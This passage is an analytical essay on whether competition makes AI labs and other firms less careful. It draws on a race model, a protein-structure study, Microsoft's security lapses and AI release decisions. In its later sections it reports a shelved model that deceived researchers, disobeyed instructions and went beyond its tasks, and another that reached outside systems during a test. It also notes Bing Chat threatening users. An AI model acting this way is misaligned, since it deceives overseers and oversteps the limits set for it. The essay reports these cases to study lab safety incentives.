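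Adding teams can occasionally lower the risk. If capabilities range up to 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

Among five teams that don't know their own or each other's capabilities, halving enmity, or how much each team stands to lose from a rival's success, cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. A lab that expects several firms to prosper has less to lose from a rival's success than one that expects a single winner, so the race would be somewhat safer if labs shared Amodei's forecast that three or four of them will be profitable.

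The model assumes that competition makes teams careless, so it cannot show that this is true of real teams. In the model, a team with no rivals would gain nothing by skipping precautions, so it would always choose complete safety. The model also has one race with one prize, whereas AI labs release new AI systems every few months, and a lab that loses one round can win the next. If there is a disaster in the model, the winner loses everything. A real company may bear only part of the harm it causes, and would then have a reason to skip precautions even without a rival.

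### Structural biologists in a hurry

Biologists who work out the shapes of proteins compete to publish first. They deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public database that records how well each proposed structure fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used these records to test whether competition lowers the quality of the work.

Hill and Stein first used what scientists knew before starting work on each protein, such as which organism it came from and how many papers already mentioned it, to predict how many citations it would attract. Promising proteins attracted more competition. A protein near the top of the ranking had about a 10% chance of being in a recorded race, in which another team was working on the same structure, compared with about 6% for one near the bottom. Hill and Stein combined three measures of fit into one quality score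 and compared the two groups.

Work on promising proteins might be of lower quality simply because those proteins are harder to study. The study therefore also looked at structural-genomics groups, which have less reason to race because they receive public money to map as many proteins as possible and publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals. If difficulty alone explained the lower quality, these groups' work on promising proteins should have suffered just as much, but it suffered less.

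| Comparison | Difference in time | Difference in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Promising and unpromising proteins, university and company labs | 2.5 months faster | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same, minus the difference among structural-genomics groups | More than 4 months faster | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Structures in a recorded race and all others | 5 months faster | Almost none |
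| Survey: biologists told to expect a rival and those told not to | 11 months instead of 17 | Score for planned checks 3.4% lower |

The second row gives the best estimate of competition's effect. If quality scores follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.4 standard deviations moves a structure from the middle of the ranking down to about a third of the way from the bottom.

The third row seems to contradict it. Hill and Stein argue that recorded races measure competition poorly, because a scientist hurries when she fears a rival, whether or not one exists. This is reasonable, but it means their result depends on using a protein's promise as a stand-in for that fear.

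In their survey, Hill and Stein told 309 structural biologists, chosen at random, either that another team was almost certainly working on the same project or that probably none was. Those who expected a rival planned to finish about a third sooner but to skip few of their checks. They may have planned to work harder, or been reluctant to admit how many checks they would skip. A wider survey of 8,237 researchers found the same pattern in most fields. Competition appears to speed up work much more than it reduces care.

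Other scientists later recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. An AI lab can also replace a faulty model, but it cannot undo what people have already done with that model.

### Microsoft's delayed repair

In June 2024 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had put off fixing a known security weakness while it was trying to win government cloud contracts. Andrew Harris, a security specialist at the company, had found the weakness in a product that let employees use nearly all their work programs with one sign-on. An intruder who had broken into a customer's own servers could steal a key from this product and forge passes to the customer's cloud accounts, leaving almost no trace.

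Harris suggested telling customers to turn off single sign-on as a temporary fix. By his account, a product manager objected that this would warn hackers, inconvenience federal employees and endanger Microsoft's chance of winning a Pentagon contract worth billions of dollars. Microsoft would also have lost an advantage over Okta, a rival whose users had to sign on twice. Harris recalled the manager calling the refusal "a business decision, not a technical one".

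The security company CyberArk published the same weakness in 2017. Harris left Microsoft in August 2020, and the SolarWinds attack became public four months later. Russian hackers had used the weakness in that attack to steal data from several US agencies. Microsoft then advised customers to turn off the single sign-on.

Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings. It said that it had reviewed the issue several times and that its assessment matched "the industry consensus". This claim has some support, because about ten researchers from various companies also dismissed the weakness when CyberArk described it to them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in 2021 that hackers had used the technique in only 15% of the 60 cases the company had identified by then.

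Harris now works for a competitor of Microsoft, but former colleagues supported parts of his account. The concern about Okta came directly from competition. Former employees also said that Nadella was pressing Azure's product teams to catch up with Amazon, and that staff earned promotions by releasing features rather than fixing security bugs. The objection about federal employees is less clearly a result of competition, since a company with no rivals might also hesitate to disrupt a large customer's work.

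### How other cloud providers handled the same risk

Hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into Microsoft's email service in 2023 and read the mail of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the attack and that its security culture was "inadequate". The attack was separate from SolarWinds, so the review neither confirms nor refutes Harris's account.

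The hackers had a digital key that Microsoft created in 2016 and had meant to retire in March 2021. Microsoft stopped replacing such keys by hand that year, after manual replacement contributed to a large outage, and it had not finished building a system to replace them automatically.

Google, by contrast, replaced keys automatically where it could and kept a record of the passes it issued so that it could recognise forgeries. AWS signed each request individually, and each signature authorised only that one action.

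All three companies were competing for the same customers. Google was further behind Amazon than Microsoft was, yet it rebuilt its sign-on system after hackers attacked it in 2009. Competition therefore did not force cloud providers to neglect security. A lack of competition does not guarantee good security either. In 2002, when Windows had few serious rivals, Bill Gates had to tell Microsoft's staff to choose security over new features.

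The US State Department discovered the 2023 attack only because it had paid extra for detailed records of who opened its mail. British victims had not paid for these records, which made the attack harder to investigate. The Cyber Safety Review Board said providers should stop charging for them. A provider in a highly competitive market might have included them to win customers, so charging extra looks more like a result of too little competition than too much.

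Neither attack appears to have hurt Microsoft's business much. It won a share of the Pentagon's cloud contract, and by June 2024 its share price had risen 106% since the news of SolarWinds. Harris's former manager told ProPublica that Microsoft's teams felt they had to do whatever it took to win new markets because customers "tend to buy that product forever". Lock-in makes haste more tempting because it raises the reward for winning customers early and makes them less likely to leave if they are later disappointed.

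Microsoft eventually changed its position. According to the radio station WFDD, Smith accepted responsibility in 2024 for every issue in the board's report. Nadella told employees to put security first whenever it conflicted with another priority.

### Hurried AI releases

Google announced a conversational AI model called LaMDA in May 2021 but gave the public only limited demonstrations of it. Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, in February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. Microsoft launched Bing Chat the next day.

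The launches of Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat both went badly. Google's advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Within ten days of launching Bing Chat, Microsoft limited it to five questions per conversation because the chatbot had insulted and threatened users in longer ones. Bloomberg later reported that a Google employee had begged the company not to launch Bard.

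Google held its chatbot back until its rival OpenAI released ChatGPT, which is the closest thing in AI to a before-and-after test of whether competition makes firms less careful. But Google also learned from ChatGPT's release that millions of people wanted a chatbot and would tolerate its mistakes. A monopolist that learned this from its own trial might have launched too, though probably not so quickly.

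In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess its newest models, compared with months in the past. One tester said that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

That month OpenAI also revised its safety policy to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce the decision publicly and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. One argument for the clause is that keeping a dangerous model from criminals prevents less harm if they can already use another. But if every lab adopted the clause, the least careful lab could lower the standard for all of them.

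### Releases that OpenAI held back

OpenAI has also held models back while its rivals pressed ahead. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for ChatGPT and Codex in October, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026). During testing, the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

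The decision came within a week of OpenAI and Anthropic cutting prices on the same day, so OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release a better model. The decision is therefore good evidence that competition does not always override safety tests. However, a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions would also be a poor product for the businesses OpenAI was trying to win. The decision is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that served its customers well but endangered other people.

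OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A lab that skips one model in such a fast series loses much less than it would by losing the single race that Armstrong and colleagues describe. Rapid releases may therefore leave labs less time for each test but also less to lose by acting on a bad result.

A month earlier, OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run to strengthen its safeguards. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased model had reached outside systems during an internal test of its hacking ability. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

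The law may explain some of this caution. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document on how its safety practices meet new requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI says some of these practices go further than the law requires.

The labs' leaders have also asked for limits that would apply to everyone. Altman and Amodei joined other industry leaders in September in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI has promised to work with other labs on common standards and support international rules on when development should slow or stop. Companies that want to slow down but fear doing so alone might take these positions, but so might established companies that want rules their smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

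### What the labs would have done without rivals

Suppose a lab used to test each model for 24 weeks and now tests for four. If better tools alone would have cut testing to eight weeks, competition accounts for only four of the 20 weeks cut. Outsiders can see how long the lab tested before and how long it tests now, but not how long it would test without competition.

The same problem affects the cases that reflect well on a lab. If a lab delays a model by four weeks but would have delayed it by 12 without rivals, competition has made it less careful, even though the delay looks like evidence of care. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that the company has a minimum standard, but not whether that standard would be higher with less competition.

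The known cases are also unrepresentative. The public hears about shortened tests when a tester complains, and about shelved models when a company confirms them or someone leaks the news. Nobody outside the labs can count the models that passed after a hurried test or that a lab quietly delayed.

Hill and Stein could separate competition from other causes because they had an objective measure of quality and a group of scientists with little reason to race. No leading AI lab has so little reason to race. The next best approach would be to collect the testing schedule for every model that was nearly ready when a rival unexpectedly released one, and check whether labs cut more of the remaining tests than they did for models that faced no such surprise. Researchers would need the labs' internal records, a source METR has already used to study the pace of research at Anthropic. They would also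 need to count the faults that testers missed, because a short test with good tools can find more than a long one with poor tools.

### Who pays for a careless release

Suppose another month of testing would cut the chance of an accident that causes $100 billion of harm by one percentage point. The extra testing would prevent $1 billion of harm on average. Waiting costs the lab $100 million in delayed profit if it has no close rival, and $500 million if customers would go elsewhere. The table shows what a lab that cared only about money would do.

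| | Lab would pay for all the harm | Lab would pay for a fifth of it |
|---|---|---|
| No close rival | Waits | Waits |
| Close rival | Waits | Releases |

In this example, it takes both competition and harm to others to make the lab careless. A lab that expects to pay for only a fifth of the harm gains $200 million from the test, which covers the cost of waiting only if the lab has no close rival.

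Cloud is a poor guide here because its security failures mostly harmed the provider's own customers. They had a contract with the provider, could demand repairs or compensation, and could threaten to leave. The low rate of switching in Britain suggests that threats to leave were weak, but they gave the provider some reason to be careful. The Pentagon and the State Department could also make their complaints heard.

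AI can harm people who aren't the lab's customers. A criminal might use a lab's model to break into the computers of a hospital that has never bought anything from the lab. The hospital can't punish the lab by taking its business elsewhere, and it may struggle to prove which model the criminal used. Even if the victims of an accident won in court, the lab couldn't pay them more than it owns, so a large enough accident would leave some of them uncompensated.

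Outsiders can be at risk before a lab has sold anything. The model that reached outside systems in OpenAI's test had no customers who could have demanded better safeguards. A lab can stop a test or withdraw a model that runs on its own machines, much as Microsoft cancelled the stolen key in 2023, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.
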